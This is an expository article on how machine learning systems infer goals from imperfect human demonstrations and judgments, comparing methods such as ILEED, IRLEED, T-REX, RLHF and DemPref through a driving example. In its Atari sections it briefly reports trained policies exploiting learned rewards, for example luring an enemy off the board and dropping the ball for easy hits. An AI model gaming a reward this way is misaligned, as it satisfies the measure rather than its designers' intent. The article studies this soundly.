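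The realistic account also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. It reverses the reward and uses a planner that first flips the sign of any reward it receives. Flipping a sign takes almost no extra code, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid. This is the same ambiguity as between β = 1 and β = −1, but it does not depend on the Boltzmann formula.

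The proof has limits. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages that can briefly express simple operations such as a sign flip. They conjecture that realistic pairs are more complex, citing evidence about human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

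People do infer one another's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Some of these are modest. In the example with A and B, it is enough to assume that the person picks what they prefer more often than not, which rules out β = −1. That assumption does not help with rolling stops, where the firm needs to know that a choice most drivers make most of the time is a mistake.

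Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a different way, by posing what he called the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. It is easy only in that it leaves out the practical obstacles, and Christiano considers it wide open.

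Christiano argues that the reason to infer a person's goals is to do better than that person. A more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. To avoid this, a system needs an error model, which describes how people's behaviour departs from their goals and so identifies what to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Developers can't train it by rewarding accurate predictions, because explanations that divide the same behaviour differently into goals and mistakes can predict it equally well. Christiano also doubts that writing down an error model would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

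Christiano allows that the approach works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He counts driving from one place to another as narrow, but not designing a city or running a company. The firm can therefore reasonably hope to separate late braking from the drivers' goals, though for rolling stops it still needs an outside standard such as the traffic code.

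### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

The most common practical response is to let demonstrators differ and to estimate how good each one is. The firm's recordings come from a thousand drivers, and it knows which driver made which recording. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues used this information in ILEED, a method they presented in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022). ILEED assumes that each person mixes the ideal policy with random choice:

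π(a | s, person) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n

Here π* is the ideal policy, n is the number of available actions and ρ is the person's skill, between 0 and 1. If there are four actions and only one is right, a driver with a skill of 0.8 picks it 85% of the time, 80% through skill and 5% by luck. Skill can depend on the situation, so a driver may be excellent on motorways and poor at parking. Training searches for the ideal policy and the skill levels that together make the recordings most probable. If everyone's skill is 1, the method becomes ordinary behaviour cloning.

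Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on a task in which a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. Six people of varying ability had supplied 300 demonstrations. Averaged over seven subsets of the data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong cloning method. With all 300 demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. In a simulation with three tasks, each demonstrator was expert at one and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator had an average score of 0.44, while the learned policy scored 0.70. When all three demonstrators were experts at all three tasks, the policy scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

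The method also estimated the skill of chess players without any information about their ratings. Using about 10 million online games, restricted to endings with only kings and pawns, it placed five groups of players in the correct order, although the estimates were close together, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

ILEED's error model is still as simple as the Boltzmann one. It treats every mistake as a random choice, so a habit that all the drivers share looks like the ideal policy. The method can also confuse an ideal policy with a low-skill version of a more decisive one. Beliaev and colleagues prove that it recovers the right policy under certain conditions, including advance knowledge of which skills each situation requires.

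ILEED estimates a policy, not a reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani's later method, IRLEED, infers a reward and models two kinds of error in each demonstrator. The first is imprecision, which is measured by a β for each person. A driver who brakes erratically has a low β. The second is bias, such as a driver's consistent overvaluing of speed. Person i acts on the reward θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward shared by everyone and εᵢ is that person's distortion of it. IRLEED gives more weight to precise demonstrators when it updates the shared reward.

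In a simulated grid with three rewarding corners, the demonstrators visited one corner too often. Maximum-entropy inference overvalued that corner, while IRLEED largely removed the bias. Across 121 mixtures of precision and bias, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined a trained program's play on two Atari games with recordings of human players. With the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, while a method without the error model scored 755 and 8,182. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED again did better than that method with mixed data, but it did worse than when it learned from the expert alone.

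IRLEED can separate a bias from the goal only if demonstrators differ in that bias. If every driver undervalues full stops by the same amount, the program can move that amount from each driver's bias to the shared reward and predict the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution and give no guarantee of finding it. Their practical version also penalises large biases to avoid explaining everything as individual distortion. If all demonstrators share a habit, this penalty favours treating it as part of the goal.

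In November 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues published a method that can in principle handle some widespread mistakes. *Imitating the Imperfect* assumes that all demonstrators switch between the same two policies, one ideal and one flawed, and differ only in how often they use each. The flawed policy need not be random. The method first trains a classifier to estimate which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Suppose one driver follows the ideal policy 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and they supply equal amounts of data. An action almost certainly belongs to the ideal policy if the classifier gives a 90% chance that it came from the first driver, and to the flawed policy if that chance is 10%.

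The method starts with a guess at these percentages, scores every action, counts how many of each driver's actions look ideal, updates the percentages from those counts, and repeats. It then uses the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning and refines them as the policy trains.

Pan, Lu and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and swimming robots, with six simulated demonstrators each supplying 5,000 recorded actions. When the share of ideal actions ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators, the new method's policy earned at least twice as much reward as every competing method that had to learn from the mixed data. On the four-legged robot it scored 6,085, compared with 1,744 for the best of those competitors and 5,660 for an older method that received only the ideal actions. Even when no demonstrator followed the ideal policy more than 15% of the time, the new method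 scored 5,932. However, the demonstrators were all trained programs whose behaviour fits the two-policy assumption, whereas real drivers have many different faults.

The scores can come out reversed, with the flawed policy labelled ideal, because swapping the two labels and the two percentages leaves every prediction unchanged. The reversed β had the same cause. Pan, Lu and colleagues solved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one worked about as well. If some of the firm's drivers stop at empty junctions more often than others, the method might separate stopping from rolling through. But the recordings would not show which is right, and an expert who thinks rolling stops are fine would give the wrong answer.

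### Inferring the action a person meant to take

Sagheb and Losey's Counterfactual Behavior Cloning makes a more modest inference about the action a person meant to take, rather than the goal behind it. It searches for a policy that is both confident and close to the recordings, within a radius that the designer sets around each recorded action.

For each recorded moment, the loss has two parts. One is large if the policy gives much probability to actions outside the radius, and the other is large if it spreads probability over many actions inside it. Suppose a driver steers through the same bend ten times, with the wheel at a slightly different angle each time. A flexible model trained by ordinary cloning may learn to reproduce this variation. The new loss is lower for a policy that picks one angle within the radius of all ten.

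Sagheb and Losey had 20 people steer a robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes each. They pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples of five sizes, from 200 to 3,200 recorded moments, with ten runs at each size. Their method hit the puck more often than three others: ordinary cloning, a method that favours the most common actions, and a version of ILEED run without labels for who made each recording. The missing labels probably explain much of ILEED's poor result, since it was designed to use them.

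In simulations with the same 20 people, increasing the radius first improved performance, then reduced it because the policy became too simple for the task. If the radius covers every possible action, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation has the lowest possible loss whatever the person showed, so the demonstrations carry no information, as when β = 0. Even a moderate radius doesn't correct habits. If most drivers roll through a junction at about the same speed, nothing in the method moves the policy away from that speed, even if a full stop lies within the radius.

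### Keeping every goal that fits

The methods so far choose one explanation of the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps all the rewards that remain possible. For each demonstrator k, someone specifies an upper limit εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method discards every reward under which any demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit. The remaining rewards form the *feasible reward set*.

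To state this exactly, Kim and colleagues describe behaviour by its *occupancy* d, which is the share of time spent on each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. A reward r gives each combination a score of at least 0, and the scores add up to 1. The behaviour earns r · d, the average of the scores weighted by occupancy. A reward survives if, for every demonstrator,

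max r · d′ − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

where the maximum is over all possible behaviours d′.

For example, if A has a reward of x and B has a reward of 1 − x, the person who chose A in eight of ten trials earns an average of 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x). With ε = 0, only x = 0.5 fits this behaviour, which implies that the person is indifferent. With ε = 0.1, every x from about 0.44 to 0.75 fits. If a second demonstrator always picks A and the firm declares that person perfect, x cannot be below 0.5. Together, the two demonstrators narrow x to between 0.5 and 0.75.

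Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues measure how close it has come to the truth by a gap G. This is the furthest that the truly optimal policy could fall short under any surviving reward. They prove that

G ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

Here d* is the occupancy of the optimal policy. The minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators, where d is the averaged occupancy and ε is the averaged limit. ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. Suppose two demonstrators have limits of 0.02 and 0.04, and the equally weighted average of their occupancies differs from d* by a total of 0.05. Then G is at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, even if neither demonstrator alone is that close to the optimum.

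A second theorem covers groups in which even the blend is far from optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. This requires tight limits, because knowing that someone is at most 10% short of the best rules out more rewards if they really are about 10% short.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy inference on a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals that an optimal traveller would know how to use. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew only one portal. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell short by an average of 0.389 under the reward that the new method selected and 0.564 under the maximum-entropy reward. With 20 demonstrators, the average shortfalls were 0.043 and 0.550. Maximum-entropy inference barely improved because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do most often, and most of them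 did not use any given portal.

A small language-model experiment had a similar design. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made mistakes with the other four. When comparing the correct answer with an answer containing at most one error, the feasible-set method scored the correct answer higher 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum-entropy inference averaged 32%, below the 50% that giving every answer the same score would achieve.

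The paper also compares its method with ranking methods such as T-REX, which learn a reward from demonstrations ordered from worse to better. Kim and colleagues prove that for some datasets their own bound is arbitrarily small, while both the ranking and maximum-entropy estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount. This shows that the older methods can fail, but not that they usually do. The grid experiment leaves out ranking, which Kim and colleagues say performed worse and needs an ordering that their demonstrators lacked.

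All these guarantees depend on correct limits. If a limit is too low, the method can discard the true reward. Suppose the person in the example wanted only B but fell short by 0.8, perhaps because the labels were swapped. A declared limit of 0.1 would then rule out the true reward. A limit of 0.8 would keep it, but would also keep every other reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and lowering them while checking how well the resulting policy performs. That check needs a measure of performance that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

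The firm would face this problem with its rolling stops. How far a driver falls short depends on how bad a rolling stop is, which is what the firm wanted to learn from the method. With generous limits, the set includes rewards that favour stopping and rewards that favour rolling through. The method then selects the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline, such as random driving. Drivers roll through more often than a random policy would, so the method tends to select a reward that favours rolling through.

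### Inferring a reward from written answers

Developers can also infer a reward from the written answers that they would otherwise use for supervised fine-tuning. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. It looks for a reward model whose best policy makes the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. That policy has a Boltzmann form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

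Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward and π₀ the model after ordinary fine-tuning. The method alternates between two steps. First, the current language model answers the prompts, and the reward model learns to score each demonstrated answer above the language model's answer. Then reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn higher scores.

This method assumes that the demonstrated answer is better. The program labels the demonstration "preferred" and the model's answer "rejected" in every pair, without anyone comparing the two. If a person wrote that a popular myth is true and the model correctly said that it is false, the reward model would learn to score the myth higher.

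The method nevertheless did better than fine-tuning alone. Zeng and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model with a public set of dialogues. After two rounds, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. The reward model's average accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs rose from 56% to 70%, although on the safety questions it fell from 62% to 49%. In a second experiment, a small model learned to summarise online posts. Its demonstrations came not from people but from a larger model that developers had already trained on human preferences. The small model's summaries won 33% of comparisons with the larger model's, up from 24% after fine-tuning alone.

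These gains more likely come from reducing the learner's own errors than from correcting mistakes in the demonstrations. The language model practises on its own answers and is trained on how they differ from the demonstrated ones. The reward model stops changing on average once the language model's answers match the demonstrations, so the target is the same as in cloning. To learn that a demonstrated answer is worse than the language model's, the reward model would need at least some comparisons in which someone preferred the language model's answer.

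## The case for putting demonstrations before human judges

The main reason to collect human judgments as well as demonstrations is that people can identify better behaviour than they can produce. Someone who parks badly can still tell which of two cars is parked better, but a recording of their own parking shows only what they managed to do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Their example is a robot that is hard for anyone to steer because it has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

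*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, applies the argument to writing. Many of the developers first preferred to train on answers written by annotators, but they came to think that a model trained this way also learns the worst answers and cannot write better than the best annotator. People arguably differ less when comparing two answers than when writing their own, and they can judge answers that none of them could have written. The developers liken this to appreciating art without being an accomplished artist.

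People may also want something different from what they do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites research in which people did not want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they did. A driver who rolls through stop signs might, as a passenger, prefer a car that stops. If so, human judgments could give the firm the outside standard that its recordings lack.

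### Scoring the recordings

The firm could ask people to grade its recordings before training. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses a *confidence score*, the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy. If seven out of ten people mark an action as optimal, its score is 0.7. Even recordings of experts need such scores, because experts make mistakes. Professional basketball games, for example, average 14.3 turnovers, according to the paper.

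Training then gives each action a weight of r/α, where r is its score and α is the share of all recorded actions that are optimal. If half the actions are optimal, an action with a score of 0.9 counts 1.8 times and one with a score of 0.1 counts 0.2 times. The weighted recordings have the same distribution as recordings of the optimal policy alone.

Scoring every action would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues developed two methods that need scores for only some of them. Both build on a form of imitation learning that trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's actions from demonstrated ones and rewards the policy when the classifier mistakes its actions for demonstrated ones. One method, 2IWIL, trains a separate model to predict the missing scores, then uses the scores to weight the demonstrated actions. The other, IC-GAIL, mixes the policy's actions with poor ones in the same proportion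 as in the demonstrations. If the classifier cannot distinguish this mixture from the demonstrations, the policy's actions must match the optimal actions in the demonstrations.

In tests on simulated robots, an optimal policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the recordings, and 20% of the actions had scores. Both methods did much better than imitation that ignored the scores or used only the scored actions, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm. However, the scores came from a classifier, not people, and random noise does not represent a mistake that all graders share, such as thinking rolling stops are fine.

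Weighting also cannot add behaviour that the recordings lack. If no driver ever stopped at a junction, no set of weights would teach the car to stop there. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), estimated scores are likely to drift towards the poor demonstrations when most of the demonstrations are poor.

### Ranking the recordings and learning a reward

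Judges can also say which of two recordings is better. The usual way to turn such verdicts into a reward is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers recording A to recording B as

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the total reward over a recording. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, applied to a judge's choice between recordings. Only the difference in reward matters, and a lead of one unit again gives a 73% chance of being preferred. Chess ratings predict the results of games in a similar way.

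A *reward model* is usually a neural network that learns R from the judges' verdicts. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(preferred ≻ rejected)

where the sum runs over all the compared pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model puts the preferred recording two units ahead, and 2.13 if it puts it two units behind. When judges split three to one over the same pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1 units.

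A system that learns from ranked demonstrations can do better than every demonstrator. Suppose three trips contain ten, eight and six rolling stops, and a judge ranks them in that order from worst to best. Maximum-entropy inference fits a reward that leads to about eight rolling stops, the average. A reward model trained on the ranking can instead learn a penalty for each rolling stop, so that a trip with none scores higher than any recorded trip. This requires drivers who differ in how often they make rolling stops and a judge who cares about the difference. The reward model could also learn to reward something else that separates the trips, such as better weather on the higher-ranked ones.

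Brown, Goo and colleagues tested this idea with their method T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings of programs at different stages of training and ranked the recordings by game score. They trained a reward model on short excerpts with the score hidden, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

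The T-REX policy beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best recording. In Hero it scored zero, while the best recording scored 13,235. In Q\*bert it averaged 32,346 against a best recording of 800, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recordings: luring an enemy off the edge of the board. With recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

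The rankings in those tests were correct. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the programs' games, and took the majority of six votes on each pair. The majority agreed with the true ranking on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The resulting policies still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, with 63% agreement, the policy averaged 3,457 points, against 1,332 for the best recording. In Enduro, with 59% agreement, the policy scored almost nothing. Scattered mistakes can partly cancel out because one reward function has to fit all the pairs at once, but not always enough to produce a good policy.

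### Comparing the policy's own attempts

Rankings of human drivers reveal little about mistakes that only the car makes, such as drifting onto the verge and failing to recover. To catch those mistakes, judges need to see the car's own attempts. Judging a model's own attempts is also the basis of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) for language models, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as currently the dominant technique for shaping a model beyond its pretraining. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on written answers. People then rank the model's outputs, developers train a reward model on the combined rankings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

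Christiano and colleagues used the same approach on simulated robots and Atari games, though without demonstrations. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and usually took three to five seconds to choose between them. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks. The reward model and the policy trained at the same time, so judges kept seeing the policy's latest behaviour.

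Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless judges by assuming a 10% chance that a verdict was random. If the model predicts a preference with probability P, the adjusted probability is 0.9P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%. No verdict can therefore add more than 3 to the loss, whereas one mistaken click on a pair with a reward gap of ten units would otherwise add about 10. The adjustment accounts for random mistakes but not for a mistaken preference shared by all the judges.

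### Drawing several outputs and keeping the best

A reward model can improve results without any further training of the policy. In *best-of-n*, a program draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ for the same prompt x and returns the one with the highest score:

best = argmax r(x, yᵢ)

A human judge could make the same choice directly. To work out how good the judge has to be when n = 2, suppose each output is right with probability p, independently of the other. Suppose also that when exactly one is right, the judge picks it with probability q.

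| Outputs | Probability | Chance that the chosen output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | p² | 1 |
| Exactly one right | 2p(1 − p) | q |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² | 0 |

The accuracy after judging is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting the original accuracy p leaves a gain of

p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.75, both outputs are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. The judge picks correctly in three quarters of those 48%, which is another 36% of all cases, so accuracy rises from 60% to 72%.

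The judge therefore only needs to pick the right output more often than chance when one output is right and the other is wrong. The formula does not include the judge's own ability to do the task, so a judge who would answer correctly less than 60% of the time can still raise the policy's accuracy above 60%.

If a policy never produces the right answer to a prompt, p is zero and judging gains nothing. Average accuracy can hide this problem. A policy that always answers 60% of the prompts correctly and always fails on the other 40% has an accuracy of 60%, but even a perfect judge could not improve it, because its two outputs for each prompt are always both right or both wrong.

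A judge who does worse than chance lowers accuracy, from 60% to 48% when q = 0.25. This can happen on some prompts even when the judge does better than chance on average. Suppose q is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the other half, where the judge believes a popular myth. Overall accuracy rises by 4.8 percentage points, but accuracy on the prompts about the myth falls by 9.6 points.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. These rates are only rough estimates of q, because experts make mistakes too and not every pair has one right output. If the rates held for pairs with exactly one right output, they would raise accuracy from 60% to about 70% with the human annotators and 67% with the AI annotators.

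Drawing more outputs raises the best accuracy a judge can achieve by choosing among them. If each output is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 97% for p = 0.6 and n = 4. Habits are harder to remove this way because the better action is rare. If the cloned car plans a full stop 15% of the time and a perfect judge picks among four plans, the car still rolls through 52% of the time. It would need 19 plans to stop at least 95% of the time.

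### How a habit survives the penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so it no longer has to produce several outputs to get a good one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, because the reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those that people judged, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, set out the standard objective. For a single output y to a prompt x, training maximises

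E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the cloned policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has the same form as in Zeng and colleagues' method, but with the reward divided by λ:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The judges' reward therefore multiplies the cloned policy's probabilities but does not replace them. Suppose the cloned car rolls through 85% of empty junctions, and judges prefer a clip with a full stop 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives stopping a reward one unit higher than rolling through. With λ = 1, the odds of rolling through fall by a factor of e, from the drivers' 5.67:1 to about 2.1:1. The car still rolls through 68% of the time, despite the judges' preference for stopping.

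Li and colleagues explain this result by showing that the final policy acts on the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one learned from the comparisons. In the example, the drivers' habit implies 1.73 units in favour of rolling through, which outweighs the judges' one unit in favour of stopping.

Collecting more comparisons does not help here, because it only makes the estimate of the one-unit reward gap more precise. A weaker penalty makes rolling stops less frequent. The car rolls through 43% of the time with λ = 0.5 and almost never with λ = 0.1. But a weaker penalty also gives the policy more room to exploit mistakes in the reward model. If judges don't notice rolling stops, the reward gap is zero and the car keeps rolling through 85% of the time at any λ.

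The same formula keeps very rare actions rare. Suppose the cloned policy takes an action once in a million times, and its reward from the judges is five units higher than any other action's. With λ = 1, the action still occurs only about 150 times in a million. An action that has zero probability under the cloned policy stays at zero.

*Direct preference optimisation*, a popular alternative to RLHF, does not avoid this effect, because it still uses the cloned policy as the reference. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of π and π₀, substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

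### Demonstrations and comparisons together in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A policy that starts at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so judges have nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Demonstrations show the policy where to go, and comparisons can then improve it beyond what was demonstrated.

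Ibarz and colleagues trained a policy to imitate an expert game tester, who supplied three to nine recorded games for each of nine titles. They then collected comparisons of 1.7-second clips, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the policy further with reinforcement learning. Throughout training, an extra loss term favoured the tester's actions in situations from the recordings. In most experiments, a program that knew the game score compared the clips in place of a human judge.

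The table gives approximate average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. For the last column, a program also generated comparisons that marked the tester's clips as better than the early policy's.

| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
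| Hero | 71,023 | not stated | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where players must explore for a long time before they score. Combining demonstrations with comparisons worked better than imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons severely hurt performance unless the automatic ones were included. The combined method fell far short of the tester in most games and exceeded the tester's average only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong.

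The tester's weaknesses also carried over to the trained agents. The tester played Enduro relatively poorly, and demonstrations lowered the final score. Gradually removing the imitation term improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, the tester never used the strong tactic of tunnelling behind the wall, and automatic comparisons that favoured the tester's clips hurt performance. Brown and colleagues blame the imitation term for keeping policies below the demonstrator's level. Their own policies beat the best recording more often, but their recordings were much worse and so easier to beat.

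Ibarz and colleagues also used human judges, who chose wrongly 5% to 10% of the time. Results were similar to those with the simulated judge in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the worse results came from the judges' consistent preferences rather than mistakes. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive.

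### Letting comparisons outweigh demonstrations

DemPref, Palan and colleagues' method, uses demonstrations only to form a first guess about the reward. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, and uses the Boltzmann model to find which weights make the demonstrations likely. It then asks a person to compare pairs of trajectories, chosen to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. As comparisons accumulate, the demonstrations matter less. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that using demonstrations before comparisons is the most efficient order.

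In a driving simulation, Palan and colleagues' method learned as much about the reward from one demonstration and ten comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone. But on a simulated robot arm that was hard to control, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, which they attribute to the demonstrations' lower quality.

They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants significantly preferred DemPref and thought the robot did the task better when trained with it. Many had struggled to steer the arm. In many cases, the robot trained on demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal, often because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding collisions.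 Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a program that learns a reward model without a list of features. The program makes slightly altered copies of each demonstration and trains the model to score the original above the copies. It learns from rankings and physical corrections in the same way. Scoring the original above its copies assumes that a demonstration is better than its near neighbours, which is false when a small change would have corrected a mistake. A human ranking can then show that the changed version is better.

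Li and colleagues train one reward model on demonstrations and comparisons together. For a choice between two actions, with both kinds of data counting equally, the resulting policy takes each action as often as it appears in the pooled data:

π(A) = (demonstrations of A + comparisons won by A) / (all demonstrations + all comparisons)

Suppose the firm has 1,000 recordings from empty junctions, 850 of them with rolling stops, and 1,000 comparisons, in 270 of which the judges prefer rolling through. Under the joint method, the car rolls through (850 + 270)/2,000, or 56% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, this falls to 32%. Under RLHF with λ = 1, it would stay at 68% however many comparisons the firm collected. The joint method does not remove the habit completely, because more comparisons can only bring the rate down towards the 27% of verdicts that favour rolling through. If demonstrations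 greatly outnumber comparisons, the rate moves back up towards the drivers' 85%.

Li and colleagues report that their method beat standard RLHF on language models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters. But in the experiments with smaller models, the 10,000 "demonstrations" were answers written by a larger language model, and human judges had already chosen each one over an alternative before training began.

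## Which demonstrator errors average out and which are copied

A cloned policy learns how often its demonstrators chose each action, mistakes included. Whether it repeats those mistakes depends partly on how the developer selects actions from it. The policy can sample actions in proportion to the probabilities it learned, or it can always take the most probable one. The second method removes mistakes that only a minority of demonstrators make, but the policy then almost always makes the mistakes that most of them share.

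### Taking the most common answer

Suppose many people answer a set of two-choice questions, and each person has a 70% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. A model that perfectly clones their answers gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every question. It scores 70%, the same as the people, if it samples from those probabilities, but almost 100% if it always gives the more probable answer.

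The majority of a small group is more likely to be wrong by chance than the majority of a large one. The majority is right 78% of the time with three people per question, 92% with 11 and more than 99.99% with 101.

Now suppose that a false belief affects 20% of the questions, so that only 30% of people answer those correctly. A clone that samples scores 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. A clone that takes the most common answer scores about 80%, but it gets almost none of the affected questions right, compared with 30% for the clone that samples. Adding demonstrators who hold the same belief would make the wrong answer even more likely to be the most common one.

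Developers can move between sampling and taking the most common answer by changing a setting called *temperature*, written τ:

π_τ(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the policy samples from the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always takes the most probable action.

| Temperature | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions with a shared false belief | Overall |
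|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 80% |

For the driving firm, a low temperature would have much the same effect as maximising a reward inferred with the Boltzmann model. The car would brake late less often, but it would make a rolling stop at almost every empty junction.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. The models received only the moves and result of each game, without the rules or a view of the board.

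Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the rating of the 1000 model is nearer 1450 in another passage of the paper. The models surpassed those players only at low temperatures.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after different moves. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, at different moments from one another.

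The 1500 model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 dataset did vary less. But the two successful models also reached only about 1500, so the models' small size may also have limited them.

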